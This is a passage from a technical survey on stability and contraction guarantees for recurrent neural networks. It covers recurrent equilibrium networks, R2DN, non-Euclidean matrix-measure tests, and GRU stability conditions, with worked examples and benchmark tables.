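Different choices of the matrices give familiar properties. With Q = −I/γ, S = 0 and R = γI, the constraint bounds the incremental ℓ2 gain by γ. With Q = 0, S = I and R = −2νI, it becomes Σ ΔuᵀΔy ≥ ν Σ|Δu|², which is incremental input passivity. With Q = −2ρI, S = I and R = 0, the right side is instead ρ Σ|Δy|², and the property is called strict output passivity. Many control methods in robotics rely on passivity for stable contact with the environment.

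To certify any of these, the change in ΔxᵀPΔx plus the multiplier term 2(Δv − Δw)ᵀΛΔw must stay below the bracket in the sum. The LMI gains a row and column for Δu. The direct parameterization first constructs D₂₂, the direct path from input to output. For a gain bound, D₂₂ is γ times a matrix whose largest singular value is below 1. For input passivity, it is νI plus a matrix with positive definite symmetric part, so the direct path cannot be zero. The parameterization then adds terms to H that depend on the input and output weights. If D₂₂ = 0, the added terms for a gain bound are proportional to 1/γ. A smaller γ therefore makes E and Λ larger, and the construction divides the weights by E and Λ.

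In robot control, *BoBDeLaN* (2026) uses a REN to infer the robot's context from measurements. It prescribes an incremental bound for the REN because contraction alone does not quantify how sensitive the network is to differences in its input.

### What RENs can and cannot represent

RENs with B₁ = 0 and C₁ = 0 are linear systems, and for them the LMI reduces to the linear stability condition, so the REN set contains every stable linear system. It also contains deep feed-forward networks, with the weights from each layer to the next placed just below the diagonal of D₁₁. Setting D₁₁ = 0 gives the 2020 set, which contains the earlier sets of contracting models. A REN can also store the last N inputs in its state and pass them to a deep network. Since a contracting system depends less and less on old inputs, a long enough window captures most of its behavior. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control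 with Stability Guarantees* (2025) makes the stronger claim that RENs can approximate all contracting and Lipschitz systems.

This makes the looseness of the test less of a problem. The biased network xₜ₊₁ = tanh(1.5xₜ + 3 + uₜ) contracts for inputs up to 0.5 in size but fails the LMI, so no REN that passes can have the same weights. However, the network's slope with respect to the state stays below 0.63 in its operating range, and a different network with small slopes everywhere can approximate its behavior there.

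No contracting REN can imitate Network B, which must keep two rest points under zero input. Nor can one imitate a system that oscillates indefinitely without input, because two runs started at different points of the cycle stay out of step. The *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025) survey notes that the REN parameterizations enforce sufficient conditions for contraction, so they also exclude some networks that contract only in a measure of distance that varies with the state.

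Gates don't fit the Lur'e form because they multiply two neuron outputs, but a similar approach exists for them. *Provable State Estimation with Recurrent Models* (2026) replaces the update of a GRU, a common gated network, with zₜ₊₁ = zₜ + δκ(−αzₜ + r ⊙ n), where r is a gate, n is a candidate state and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry. The term −αz pulls any two runs together, and contraction requires it to outweigh the gated term.

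Direct parameterizations also exist in continuous time. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* (2026) treats firing-rate networks, in which each neuron relaxes towards σ of its weighted input. The paper gives a formula for every weight matrix that passes its contraction test:

W = 2√(1 − c) diag(eᵈ) S VᵀV − diag(e²ᵈ)(VᵀV)²,

with c between 0 and 1, any vector d, any full-rank V, and S with largest singular value at most 1. For a single neuron, write a = eᵈV². The formula becomes W = 2√(1 − c) S a − a², which is at most 1 − c. A weight below 1 is also what a single such neuron needs in order to contract.

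### System identification: fit against sensitivity

Revay and colleagues compared RENs with an LSTM and a plain recurrent network on two benchmarks. In the first, a shaker on the wing vibrates an F-16 on the ground, and the model must predict the readings of three accelerometers. Each model had about 118,000 parameters, with 340 neurons in the plain network, 170 in the LSTM, and 75 states and 150 neurons in each REN. The researchers trained on four experiments, tested on three others, and measured the test error as a percentage of the size of the true signal. They also ran gradient ascent over pairs of inputs to search for the largest ratio of output change to input change. The ratio found this way is a lower bound on the true gain.

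| Certified gain bound | 10 | 20 | 40 | 60 | 100 | none set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acyclic REN, largest observed gain | 8.8 | 17.5 | 36.7 | 44.9 | 60.6 | 91.0 |
| Acyclic REN, test error (%) | 30.0 | 25.7 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 17.2 | 16.2 |
| Full REN, largest observed gain | 9.1 | 17.1 | 36.0 | 44.6 | 57.9 | 85.3 |
| Full REN, test error (%) | 30.3 | 26.8 | 21.8 | 19.9 | 19.3 | 16.8 |

A gain bound of 100 lowered the acyclic REN's accuracy by one percentage point, and a bound of 10 nearly doubled its error. For the tightest bounds, the certified value was at most 14% above the true gain. The gap was larger at 100, but the test is not necessarily loose there. Training only has to keep the gain below the bound, so the true gain may be well below it, and gradient ascent may also have missed the worst case. The full D₁₁ gave no visible improvement over the acyclic form.

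With no gain bound on either network, the acyclic REN had an error of 16%, compared with 24% for the LMI-based network of 2020. The RENs with loose bounds slightly outperformed the LSTM. For a small adversarial change in the input, the outputs of the two unconstrained baselines changed 980 and 290 times as much as the input, and those of two gain-bounded RENs changed 37 and 8.6 times as much.

These numbers support the case for building in the guarantee. An observed gain is a lower bound on the true gain, so no method applied after training could certify those baselines below 980 and 290. The difference was larger on the second benchmark, an electronic circuit with heavy noise, where RENs were typically about 1% as sensitive as the plain network. However, Revay and colleagues trained the baselines only to minimize prediction error. They did not try penalizing sensitivity during ordinary training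 and certifying the result afterwards.

### Observers and feedback controllers

A contracting network can serve as an observer for a physical system. Suppose it receives the system's measurements and its next state agrees with the physical model whenever its current state is correct. The system's true trajectory is then also a trajectory of the network, and contraction makes all the network's other trajectories converge to it. If the network's one-step prediction is off by at most ρ, the eventual estimation error is at most 2ρ/(1 − α) times a factor that depends on P. The direct parameterization guarantees convergence, but training has to make ρ small. Because ρ bounds the error over the whole operating region, a low average error on training samples doesn't establish that ρ is small.

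Revay and colleagues tried this on a reaction-diffusion equation, discretized at 51 points with one sensor in the middle. They trained a contracting REN with 200 neurons on 100,000 simulated steps. When the REN started from a wrong estimate, its error quickly fell close to zero. A plain simulation from the same wrong start did not converge to the true state, which they took as a sign that the system itself is not contracting. However, the equation as printed should contract, because diffusion between fixed ends damps differences between solutions at a rate of at least π² ≈ 9.9, while the reaction term amplifies them at a rate of at most 1/8. The simulated system presumably had other coefficients, so the comparison is hard to interpret.

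The feedback example relies on the Youla parameterization, a classical result about linear plants. It starts with any stabilizing controller that contains a model of the plant and adds a correction computed from the difference between measured and predicted outputs. If the model is exact, the correction affects the plant and the model equally, so it cancels out of that difference. No feedback loop forms around the correction, and any stable system that computes it keeps the closed loop stable. If that system is a contracting REN, the closed loop is contracting.

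Revay and colleagues drew a random REN with 50 states and 500 neurons, kept its dynamics fixed and trained only its output weights, which made the training problem convex. They could draw the network at random because any random X in the direct parameterization gives a contracting network. The task was to cancel step disturbances while keeping the control signal within ±5. The nonlinear controller reacted strongly to small disturbances and gently to large ones. The linear controller had to respond in proportion to the disturbance, so keeping within the limit for large disturbances made its response to small ones too weak, and it failed to drive the output to zero. The stability guarantee covers all disturbances, but training enforced the control limit only on sample disturbances.

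### Removing the implicit layer

Solving the implicit equation at every time step is slow, and even an acyclic REN computes its neurons one after another, which makes poor use of a GPU's parallelism. *R2DN* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2025) avoids this by setting D₁₁ = 0 and replacing the scalar activation with a deep network φ whose Lipschitz constant is at most 1. The linear part must have a gain below 1 from w to v. By the small-gain theorem, a difference between two runs then dies out as it travels around the loop, because φ cannot amplify it and the linear part shrinks it.

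The parameterization resembles the REN's but separates the two parts. Existing methods produce deep networks with Lipschitz constant 1. For the linear part, one chooses C₁ and B̃ freely and forms

H = XᵀX + εI + diag(C₁ᵀC₁, B̃B̃ᵀ),

with X of size 2n whatever the number of neurons. Then E, A and B₁ follow from H as before.

The small-gain condition looks stricter than the REN's, but Barbara and colleagues argue that it is less conservative than it seems, because training adjusts the linear part and the nonlinearity φ together. For example, the network xₜ₊₁ = −0.5xₜ + σ(xₜ) has slopes between −0.5 and 0.5 and passes the REN test. In this form it fails the small-gain test, because its linear part has gain 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 from w to v. The same network can be written as xₜ₊₁ = ½φ(xₜ), where φ(x) = 2σ(x) − x has Lipschitz constant 1, and in that form it passes.

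An R2DN with L layers has about √L times as many neurons as the implicit layer of a REN with the same number of parameters. Its deep network can also be convolutional or similar to a transformer. Barbara and colleagues timed R2DNs against acyclic RENs of similar size on one graphics card.

| Task | REN | R2DN | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| System identification, per step | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | 22.4× |
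| Observer, per step | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | 30.0× |
| Feedback control, per step | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | 45.7× |
| Handwritten digits, 784 pixels in sequence | 225 ms | 8.25 ms | 27.3× |
| CIFAR-10 images, 1,024 pixels in sequence | 157 ms | 10.8 ms | 14.5× |

They also varied the size of the nonlinear part and measured how well each model could fit a fixed nonlinear function. As fitting accuracy increased, computing time rose much faster for RENs than for R2DNs. On the tasks above, R2DN did slightly worse than REN at system identification and CIFAR-10, better as an observer, and about as well on the others.

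All of these experiments used contracting models with no prescribed gain. The construction for a gain bound sets D₂₂ = 0, which Barbara and colleagues say may limit the model when the bound is tight. The number of parameters still grows with the square of the number of states. They suggest using a low-rank X or many small linear systems in parallel, but test neither. The parallel arrangement is close to the gain-bounded state-space layers that other groups have built.

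### Shrinking the state after training

Training a REN also produces its certificate P, and this has a use beyond proof. Shakib (2025), in *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation*, uses it to cut the number of states without solving another SDP. Let the columns of a matrix V span the directions to keep, so that a short state x̂ stands for the full state V x̂. After each step of the full network, the result may lie outside these directions, and the method projects it back with

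x̂ = (VᵀPV)⁻¹VᵀP x.

The projection onto the span of V's columns is orthogonal in the distance √(ΔxᵀPΔx), so it never lengthens a difference between two runs. Each step of the reduced network therefore shrinks differences at least at the certified rate, and the contraction rate, gain bound or passivity constraint carries over. The reduced network's certificate is VᵀPV. The guarantee holds for any V with independent columns, even a single column, so the choice of V affects only accuracy.

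Shakib chooses V with an iterative method that tries to keep the reduced linear part close to the original. He tested it on a randomly generated REN with 100 states, 100 neurons and a certified gain of 2, reducing it to between 1 and 50 states. With 10 states, the output error on a white-noise input was less than a tenth the size of the output, and the largest gain he observed stayed below 2 at every size. The method does not bound the output error, and its iterations may not converge. It also keeps all 100 neurons, so solving the implicit layer takes no less computation.

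## Contraction tests in other norms: matrix measures and sharp weight conditions

Most of the certificates so far measure the gap between two runs by √(ΔxᵀPΔx), and finding P requires a semidefinite program, which takes a lot of computation. Tests need less computation if they measure the gap by its largest value in any single neuron (the ℓ∞ norm) or by the sum of the gaps over all neurons (the ℓ1 norm), with a weight for each neuron. The best weights come from a linear program or a single eigenvalue computation. These tests ignore the signs of the connections between different neurons, so they fail to certify some networks that a semidefinite program would certify. The theory is simplest in continuous time, where x′ denotes the time derivative of the state.

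### The matrix measure

Suppose the gap between two runs obeys Δ′ = AΔ. After a short time h the gap is roughly (I + hA)Δ, so it has grown by a factor of at most ‖I + hA‖, where ‖·‖ is the matrix norm that goes with the chosen vector norm. The matrix measure, also called the logarithmic norm, is the corresponding growth rate:

μ(A) = lim (‖I + hA‖ − 1)/h as h falls to 0.

A norm is never negative, but a measure can be. For a single number a, the measure is a and the norm is |a|. In general μ(A) is at least the largest real part of A's eigenvalues and at most ‖A‖. With positive weights ηᵢ, the formulas are:

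| Norm | Size of x | Measure of A |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | maxᵢ \|xᵢ\|/ηᵢ | the largest, over rows i, of Aᵢᵢ + Σ \|Aᵢⱼ\| ηⱼ/ηᵢ (sum over j ≠ i) |
| ℓ1 | Σᵢ ηᵢ\|xᵢ\| | the largest, over columns j, of Aⱼⱼ + Σ \|Aᵢⱼ\| ηᵢ/ηⱼ (sum over i ≠ j) |
| ℓ2 | √(xᵀPx) | the smallest b with PA + AᵀP ⪯ 2bP |

For P = I, the ℓ2 measure is the largest eigenvalue of (A + Aᵀ)/2. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ formulas use the signed diagonal entries and the absolute values of the off-diagonal entries.

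The measure gives a contraction test for a nonlinear system x′ = f(x, u). Let J be the matrix of partial derivatives of f with respect to x. If μ(J) ≤ −c < 0 at every state and input, the gap between two runs with the same input shrinks at least as fast as e^(−ct). This is because f(x, u) − f(y, u) = M(x − y), where M is the average of J along the line from y to x. Since μ is convex, μ(M) ≤ −c as well, so over a short time h the gap is multiplied by at most 1 − ch, up to terms much smaller than h. If the inputs differ and a change Δu alters f by at most L|Δu|, the gap eventually stays within (L/c) max|Δu|, which is δISS in continuous time.

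J does not exist at states where the input to a ReLU is zero. Davydov, Proskurnikov and Bullo (2021), in *Non-Euclidean Contraction Analysis of Continuous-Time Neural Networks*, prove that checking J at almost every state is enough to establish contraction, and that this check gives the best possible rate for the chosen norm.

### Finding the weights

The condition μ(A) ≤ b in the weighted ℓ∞ norm consists of n inequalities,

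Aᵢᵢηᵢ + Σ |Aᵢⱼ|ηⱼ ≤ bηᵢ, with the sum over j ≠ i.

For a fixed b, the conditions are linear in η, so a linear program decides whether suitable weights exist, and bisection on b finds its smallest value. The ℓ1 case is the same with A transposed.

Davydov and colleagues also give the best b directly. Replacing every off-diagonal entry of A with its absolute value produces the Metzler majorant of A. The largest real part of its eigenvalues is the lowest measure any choice of weights can reach, in either norm. If every neuron influences every other, directly or through intermediate neurons, the matching eigenvector supplies η. With these weights, all n rows give the same value, so no other weights can lower the maximum. The test has only one unknown weight per neuron, far fewer unknowns than P has entries.

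The earlier example matrix with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) has an unweighted ℓ∞ measure of 2.5. With weights η = (8, 1), a gap in the second neuron counts eight times as much as one in the first, and the measure falls to 0.5 + 2/8 = 0.75. Because the second neuron receives nothing from the first, raising η₁ further brings the measure arbitrarily close to 0.5, though it never reaches it.

A weighted ℓ∞ certificate also bounds each neuron separately, since the gap between two trajectories in neuron i is at most ηᵢe^(−ct) times their initial weighted distance. The states within a given distance form a box, so these bounds avoid the looseness of an ellipsoid, which for 100 independent neurons can make each neuron's bound ten times too large.

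### Firing-rate networks call for the ℓ∞ norm

Firing-rate networks, which the previous section introduced, follow x′ = −x + Φ(Ax + u), where Φ applies a function with slopes between 0 and 1 to each coordinate. The Jacobian is −I + DA, where D is the diagonal matrix of the current slopes dᵢ. D multiplies row i of A by dᵢ, so row i of the ℓ∞ formula gives

−1 + dᵢrᵢ, where rᵢ = Aᵢᵢ + Σ |Aᵢⱼ|ηⱼ/ηᵢ.

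Each row contains only one slope, dᵢ, and the expression is linear in it, so the worst case is dᵢ = 0 or dᵢ = 1. The measure of the Jacobian is then at most −1 + max(0, μ(A)), and the network contracts if μ(A) < 1. This test avoids checking all 2ⁿ matrices given by combinations of extreme slopes.

Let A have rows (−2, 1) and (1, −2), so that each neuron inhibits itself and excites the other. The ℓ∞ norm of A is 2 + 1 = 3, so A fails a test that requires a norm below 1. Its ℓ∞ measure is −2 + 1 = −1, so it passes the measure test. Row i of the Jacobian contributes −1 − dᵢ to the Jacobian's measure, which is therefore at most −1, and the network contracts at rate 1.

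For this network, the general δISS bound limits the eventual gap between the states to max|Δu|, which is twice as large as necessary for constant inputs. The bound combines the slowest decay, at slope 0, with the strongest effect of the input, at slope 1, but a neuron cannot have both slopes at once. Comparing the two rest points directly gives a bound of max|Δu|/(1 − μ(A)) = max|Δu|/2. This bound is exact because two neurons with slope 1 and equal input changes reach it.

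Davydov and colleagues show that the rate 1 − max(0, μ(A)) is exact for the chosen weights if A is invertible and the activation's slope can get arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. Their results also cover other ranges of slopes. If μ(A) is negative, as in the example, then −1 + dᵢrᵢ never exceeds −1, however large dᵢ becomes. The network therefore contracts even with activations whose slope has no upper limit, such as the square of ReLU. Removing any neurons, or any connections between different neurons, also preserves contraction because it cannot raise the sums rᵢ.

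### Hopfield networks call for the ℓ1 norm

The Hopfield form, x′ = −x + AΦ(x) + u, applies the activation before the weights, so its Jacobian is −I + AD, where D multiplies the columns of A. The ℓ1 measure is computed column by column, so the argument above still applies, and the network contracts if the ℓ1 measure of A is below 1.

In the ℓ∞ test, each row contains the slopes of several neurons. In the worst case, dᵢ = 0, which removes neuron i's self-inhibition, and the other slopes are 1. For the example matrix, the two row bounds are −1 + η₂/η₁ and −1 + η₁/η₂. No choice of weights makes both negative, so the ℓ∞ test fails. The ℓ1 test gives a rate of 1, as before.

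If x follows the firing-rate equation with a constant input, then y = Ax + u follows the Hopfield equation with the same A. The best weights give both equations the same contraction condition, that the largest real part among the eigenvalues of the Metzler majorant is below 1. The tests use different measures of distance, which matters when a user needs a bound on x or y itself.

In the general Lur'e form, which includes RENs, the diagonal matrix of slopes is multiplied by a matrix on each side, so a single slope can affect every row and column. Davydov and colleagues use a mixed-integer linear program to compute the worst case over the slopes for fixed norm weights, but they leave open how to choose the best weights.

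### Discrete time and implicit networks

Self-inhibition helps less in discrete time, because a discrete step jumps past the rest point, whereas a continuous neuron slows down as it approaches. A single continuous firing-rate neuron with self-weight a contracts for every a < 1. The discrete network xₜ₊₁ = σ(axₜ + uₜ) needs |a| < 1. With a = −2 and slope 1, for example, each step reverses the gap between two trajectories and doubles it.

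A smaller step avoids the jump. The averaged update

xₜ₊₁ = (1 − α)xₜ + αΦ(Axₜ + u)

has the same rest point for any α between 0 and 1, and α = 1 gives the plain discrete network. Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, prove that if the ℓ∞ measure of A is below 1, this update contracts for every α up to 1/(1 − a), where a is the most negative diagonal entry of A, or 0 if there is none. In the two-neuron example the limit is 1/3, and each step at α = 1/3 shrinks the gap by at least a third. Their theorem for arbitrary norms guarantees only about 1.4% per step for the same network. With both slopes equal to 1, the update becomes unstable for α > 1/2, so the plain discrete network does not contract.

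This update computes the output of an implicit network, or deep equilibrium model, which solves x = Φ(Ax + Bu) instead of passing its input through a fixed number of layers. The solution is the rest point of a firing-rate network, so a measure below 1 guarantees that there is exactly one. To train such networks without constraints, Jafarpour and colleagues set

A = T − diag(Σⱼ|Tᵢⱼ|) + γI,

where T is any square matrix and γ < 1. The sum for row i in the measure is then γ + Tᵢᵢ − |Tᵢᵢ|, which is at most γ. The formula produces every matrix whose unweighted ℓ∞ measure is at most γ.

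Networks with 100 hidden neurons were trained on MNIST handwritten digits, and the best accuracy was averaged over five runs. The measure constraint gave 97.72%, a similar constraint on the ℓ∞ norm gave 97.21%, and an existing network with an ℓ2 measure constraint gave 97.62%. The measure constraint allows a larger set of weights than the norm constraint, but this improved accuracy only slightly. Penalizing the certified ℓ∞ Lipschitz bound during training reduced the bound by two orders of magnitude.

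### Sharp conditions in the Euclidean norm

The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ tests can be very loose when neurons inhibit one another. Suppose each of 100 neurons inhibits all the others with strength b and has no connection to itself. The largest eigenvalue of the Metzler majorant is 99b, so these tests prove contraction only when b < 1/99. The largest eigenvalue of the weight matrix is b, and if the activation slope is 1 everywhere, the network contracts for every b < 1.

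Two papers by the same four researchers give Euclidean conditions that cover this case: Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, and its extended version, *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory*. For the continuous firing-rate network with weights W and slopes between 0 and 1, the condition is that some P ≻ 0 and some positive diagonal Q satisfy

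```
[ −2(1−c)P    P + WᵀQ ]
[ P + QW      −2Q     ]  ⪯  0
```

The network then contracts at rate c in the distance √(ΔxᵀPΔx). The derivation is the same as for the basic LMI, except that the rate of change of ΔxᵀPΔx replaces its change over one step and Q replaces the multiplier Λ. For a fixed c, the condition is linear in P and Q, and a change of variables makes it linear in the weights as well.

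For symmetric weights the condition is exact. Let α be the largest eigenvalue of W. If α is negative, choosing P = −W, Q = I and c = 1 makes the off-diagonal blocks zero, and the condition holds. This case includes the two-neuron example. If α lies between 0 and 1, the papers give a P that certifies the rate 1 − α. No certificate that covers all activations with slopes in [0, 1] can guarantee a faster rate, because the identity is one of these activations and makes the network linear with exactly this rate. The mutually inhibiting neurons therefore satisfy the condition for every b < 1.

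This certificate still holds after neurons are removed, but not always after connections are removed. Three neurons that inhibit one another with strength 0.9 pass the test. Removing the two connections between neurons 1 and 2, which had limited the activity of both, raises the largest eigenvalue to 0.9√2 ≈ 1.27, and the network is unstable at slope 1.

### Comparing the sets of admissible weights

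The papers give eight conditions, covering firing-rate and Hopfield networks in discrete and continuous time, with activation slopes in [0, 1] or [−1, 1]. Any W that satisfies a discrete-time condition with factor ρ also satisfies the corresponding continuous-time condition with rate (1 − ρ²)/2, and any W that satisfies a condition for slopes in [−1, 1] also satisfies the one for slopes in [0, 1]. The strictest condition, for discrete time and slopes in [−1, 1], reduces to the earlier diagonal scaling test, WᵀQW ≺ Q. For a single neuron, only the continuous-time condition with slopes in [0, 1] holds for weights of −1 or less.

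A firing-rate network with weights W passes the contraction test exactly when the Hopfield network with weights Wᵀ does. If W is invertible, the substitution y = Wx + u also transfers the certificate between the two forms with the same W, so both forms then allow the same weights.

In the papers, "sharp" refers to the method of proof. Checking directly whether one P works for every combination of slopes takes 2ⁿ matrix inequalities. *A Nonlinear Separation Principle via Contraction Theory* describes its single inequality as the tightest condition that the S-procedure gives with incremental multipliers. That claim applies to the diagonal multipliers the paper uses. Adding the coupled incremental constraints of Vahedi Noori and colleagues, which are also valid multipliers, might admit more weights.

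The certificate requires 2Q − QW − WᵀQ ≻ 0 for some positive diagonal Q, which is also the well-posedness condition for a REN's implicit layer, but this isn't sufficient. The matrix with rows (0, 4) and (−4, 0) satisfies the condition with Q = I, and the network has a single, globally stable rest point for each constant input. But if the input alternates so that each neuron in turn has slope 1 for one time unit while the other has slope 0, some gaps between trajectories grow by a factor of about 1.9 every two time units. The papers show that no weighted Euclidean norm certifies contraction here, and the growing gap rules out every other fixed norm too.

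### Results on image classification

Gokhale and colleagues use the previous section's formula for contracting firing-rate weights in an implicit network whose weights depend on the input through small feed-forward networks that compute the formula's free parameters. They compare it on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with published results for the monotone operator network, the kind with an ℓ2 measure constraint in the earlier MNIST experiment.

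| Test | Monotone operator network | Contracting network with input-dependent weights |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.1% (84,000 parameters) | 99.33% (89,000 parameters) |
| CIFAR-10 | 74.0% (172,000 parameters) | 78.27% (134,000 parameters) |
| CIFAR-10, augmented training data | 82.0% (854,000 parameters) | 82.30% (134,000 parameters) |

The new network needs far fewer parameters on CIFAR-10, but Gokhale and colleagues do not report how much its results vary over repeated runs. The comparison also gives little evidence about the weight condition. Every W that passes also satisfies the well-posedness condition, which is all that an implicit network needs, so the new condition gives a network with fixed weights no extra freedom. The higher accuracy more likely comes from letting the weights depend on the input. However, this makes the output only locally Lipschitz, so no single gain need hold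 for all inputs. Contraction does make the solution easier to compute, because one can simulate the dynamics instead of using a splitting method that inverts a large matrix.

### What a change of norm costs

The weighted ℓ1 and ℓ∞ tests certify some matrices that the Euclidean condition does not, and vice versa. The matrix with rows (0, 1.5) and (−1.5, 0) has a Metzler majorant with largest eigenvalue 1.5, so it fails the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ tests for any weights, but the Euclidean condition certifies it with P = 1.5I, Q = I and rate 0.25.

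The opposite happens for the matrix with rows (−4, 4.8) and (−4.8, −4). Its ℓ∞ measure is 0.8, so the firing-rate network contracts at rate 0.2. But contraction cannot be proved in any weighted Euclidean norm. Swapping the two neurons and reversing the sign of one leaves the weight matrix unchanged, so if some P worked, its transformed copy would too, and so would their average, which is a multiple of I. With slope 1 in the first neuron and 0 in the second, P = I would require the matrix with rows (10, −4.8) and (−4.8, 2) to be positive definite, but its determinant is 20 − 23.04 = −3.04. Gokhale and colleagues call their set of weight matrices the largest known for this network, but it does not contain this matrix, which the 2021 test certifies.

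A contraction certificate in one norm implies contraction in every other norm at the same rate, but with a larger constant K. For n neurons, |x|∞ ≤ |x|₂ ≤ √n |x|∞. An unweighted ℓ∞ certificate for 100 neurons therefore allows the Euclidean distance between trajectories to grow temporarily by a factor of ten, and unequal weights can multiply this factor by the ratio of the largest to the smallest weight.

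Converting gain bounds between norms loses a similar factor. On CIFAR-10, Jafarpour and colleagues compared the certified robustness of their network and a monotone operator network to changes of limited size in every pixel. They had only an ℓ2 bound for the monotone operator network and converted it with the inequality above. An image has 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072 input values, so the conversion multiplied the bound by about 55. Part of their network's certified advantage may therefore come from the conversion. Their network also resisted an actual attack of this kind better, and that comparison does not depend on the bound.

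## Stability conditions for LSTM and GRU networks

Nearly all the tests so far assume that the network applies a fixed scalar function to a linear combination of signals. Bonassi and Scattolini (2021), in *Recurrent Neural Network-based Internal Model Control design for stable nonlinear systems*, call the long short-term memory network (LSTM) and the gated recurrent unit (GRU) the go-to architectures for modelling physical plants. Neither fits the tests' assumption, because both use gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply other signals.

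The GRU computes its gates with the logistic sigmoid s(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ). With state x and input u, and with time indices dropped on the right, it is

z = s(W_z x + U_z u + b_z),  f = s(W_f x + U_f u + b_f),

r = tanh(W_r (f ⊙ x) + U_r u + b_r),

xₜ₊₁ = z ⊙ x + (1 − z) ⊙ r.

The update gate z sets how much of the old state survives, and the forget gate f sets how much of it enters the candidate r. The LSTM has three gates, f, i and o, each of the form s(W h + U u + b) with its own weights, and its state consists of two vectors, c and h:

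g = tanh(W_g h + U_g u + b_g),

cₜ₊₁ = f ⊙ c + i ⊙ g,  hₜ₊₁ = o ⊙ tanh(cₜ₊₁).

### Why the products cause trouble

Take two runs, a and b, and subtract the term z ⊙ x in one from the same term in the other. For each neuron the difference is

zᵃxᵃ − zᵇxᵇ = zᵃΔx + xᵇΔz.

The coefficient of Δz is the state itself, so the relation between the differences changes as the state moves, whereas the LMIs of the earlier sections need fixed linear relations. Hilgert and Schwung (2025) make the same point about the Lur'e form in *Stability Analysis of Soft Sensor-Based Control Systems*. The problem would be smaller if the gates depended only on the input, as they do in selective state-space models, because two runs with the same input would then have equal gates.

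One can write a product in Lur'e form on a bounded region, since ab = ¼(a + b)² − ¼(a − b)² and the square has bounded slopes on an interval. But those slopes range from negative to positive, and the stability test would have to cover every combination of them. The usual remedy is to use norm-based conditions instead of an LMI.

### From a box to a condition on the weights

Bonassi, Farina and Scattolini (2020), in *On the stability properties of Gated Recurrent Units neural networks*, derive conditions for the GRU in three steps, assuming inputs between −1 and 1. Here |·| is the ℓ∞ norm, and ‖·‖ is the induced matrix norm, the largest row sum of absolute values.

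The first step is to find an invariant set for the state. Each coordinate of the new state is a weighted average of the old coordinate and a number between −1 and 1, so the box where every coordinate lies between −1 and 1 is invariant for any weights and any input. A trajectory that starts outside the box enters it after finitely many steps.

Inside the box, the argument of the forget gate is at most ‖[W_f U_f b_f]‖, so f ≤ f̄ = s(‖[W_f U_f b_f]‖). Similarly, z ≤ z̄ = s(‖[W_z U_z b_z]‖) and |r| ≤ r̄ = tanh(‖[W_r U_r b_r]‖).

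The last step compares the network with a linear system in one variable. Since |tanh(v)| ≤ |v|, each neuron satisfies

|new state| ≤ (z + (1 − z) f̄‖W_r‖) |x| + (1 − z)(‖U_r‖ |u| + |b_r|).

The factor in front of |x| stays below 1 if

f̄‖W_r‖ < 1,

which is the condition for ISS. The state then decays geometrically, apart from a term proportional to the input and one proportional to the bias.

For δISS one subtracts two runs and groups the terms as

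Δxₜ₊₁ = zᵃΔx + (zᵃ − zᵇ)(xᵇ − rᵇ) + (1 − zᵃ)Δr.

The sigmoid has slope at most ¼, so with equal inputs the gates differ by at most ¼‖W_z‖ |Δx|, and the factor xᵇ − rᵇ is at most 1 + r̄. The candidate also contains a product, f ⊙ x, and the same splitting gives |Δr| ≤ ‖W_r‖(¼‖W_f‖ + f̄)|Δx|. Adding up, the gap shrinks at every step if

‖W_r‖ (¼‖W_f‖ + f̄) + ¼‖W_z‖ (1 + r̄)/(1 − z̄) < 1.

The last term is the most restrictive because its factor 1/(1 − z̄) equals 1 + eᵃ, where a = ‖[W_z U_z b_z]‖, and so grows exponentially with the norm of the update gate's weights and bias. At a = 5 the factor is about 149.

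A multi-layer GRU network is δISS if every layer satisfies the condition. Each layer after the first receives the new state of the layer below as its input. This state lies in the box, so the same formulas apply.

### A one-unit GRU, worked through

Let W_r = U_r = 1, W_f = 0.4 and W_z = 0.2, with all other weights and biases zero. Then f̄ = s(0.4) ≈ 0.599, z̄ = s(0.2) ≈ 0.550 and r̄ = tanh(2) ≈ 0.964. The ISS condition holds because 0.599 < 1. The left side of the δISS condition is 0.699 + 0.218 = 0.917, so that condition also holds.

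The proof guarantees that the gap between two runs shrinks to at most 96.3% of its previous size at each step, and that inputs differing by at most |Δu| eventually produce states at most 14.7|Δu| apart. Both bounds are pessimistic. Near zero, the gap shrinks to 75% of its previous size at each step, and a small constant input moves the rest state by about twice the input's size.

Raising W_z to 1 makes the left side 2.52, so the test fails, as it does for any W_z above about 0.27. However, in a simulation with zero input, runs that start at 1 and −1 reach 0.147 and −0.027 after ten steps. The network contracts for every input between −1 and 1, but not in the ordinary distance. At x = 1 and u = −1 the update has slope 1.16, so nearby states move apart for a step. If we instead measure the gap as the difference in x + eˣ, it shrinks by at least 7% per step, which we found by evaluating the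 derivative of one step over the whole range of states and inputs. This distance gives a state the weight 1 + eˣ = 1/(1 − z), which is large where the gate lets the state change only slowly. In one dimension every fixed norm is a multiple of the ordinary distance, so no fixed-norm test can certify this network in a single step.

### Sufficient and necessary

The published conditions are sufficient but not necessary. Linearization gives a simple necessary condition. Without biases or input, the GRU has an equilibrium at zero, where both gates equal ½, and small states approximately follow xₜ₊₁ = (½I + ¼W_r)xₜ. If an eigenvalue of this matrix has magnitude greater than 1, the network is neither ISS nor δISS.

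For a single unit, this rules out W_r above 2 or below −6. If the gates have no weights and stay at ½, the network is contracting for every W_r strictly between −6 and 2, but both conditions of Bonassi and colleagues hold only for values between −2 and 2. Their upper limit is exact, while their lower limit is −2 instead of −6 because they use the norm of W_r, which ignores its sign.

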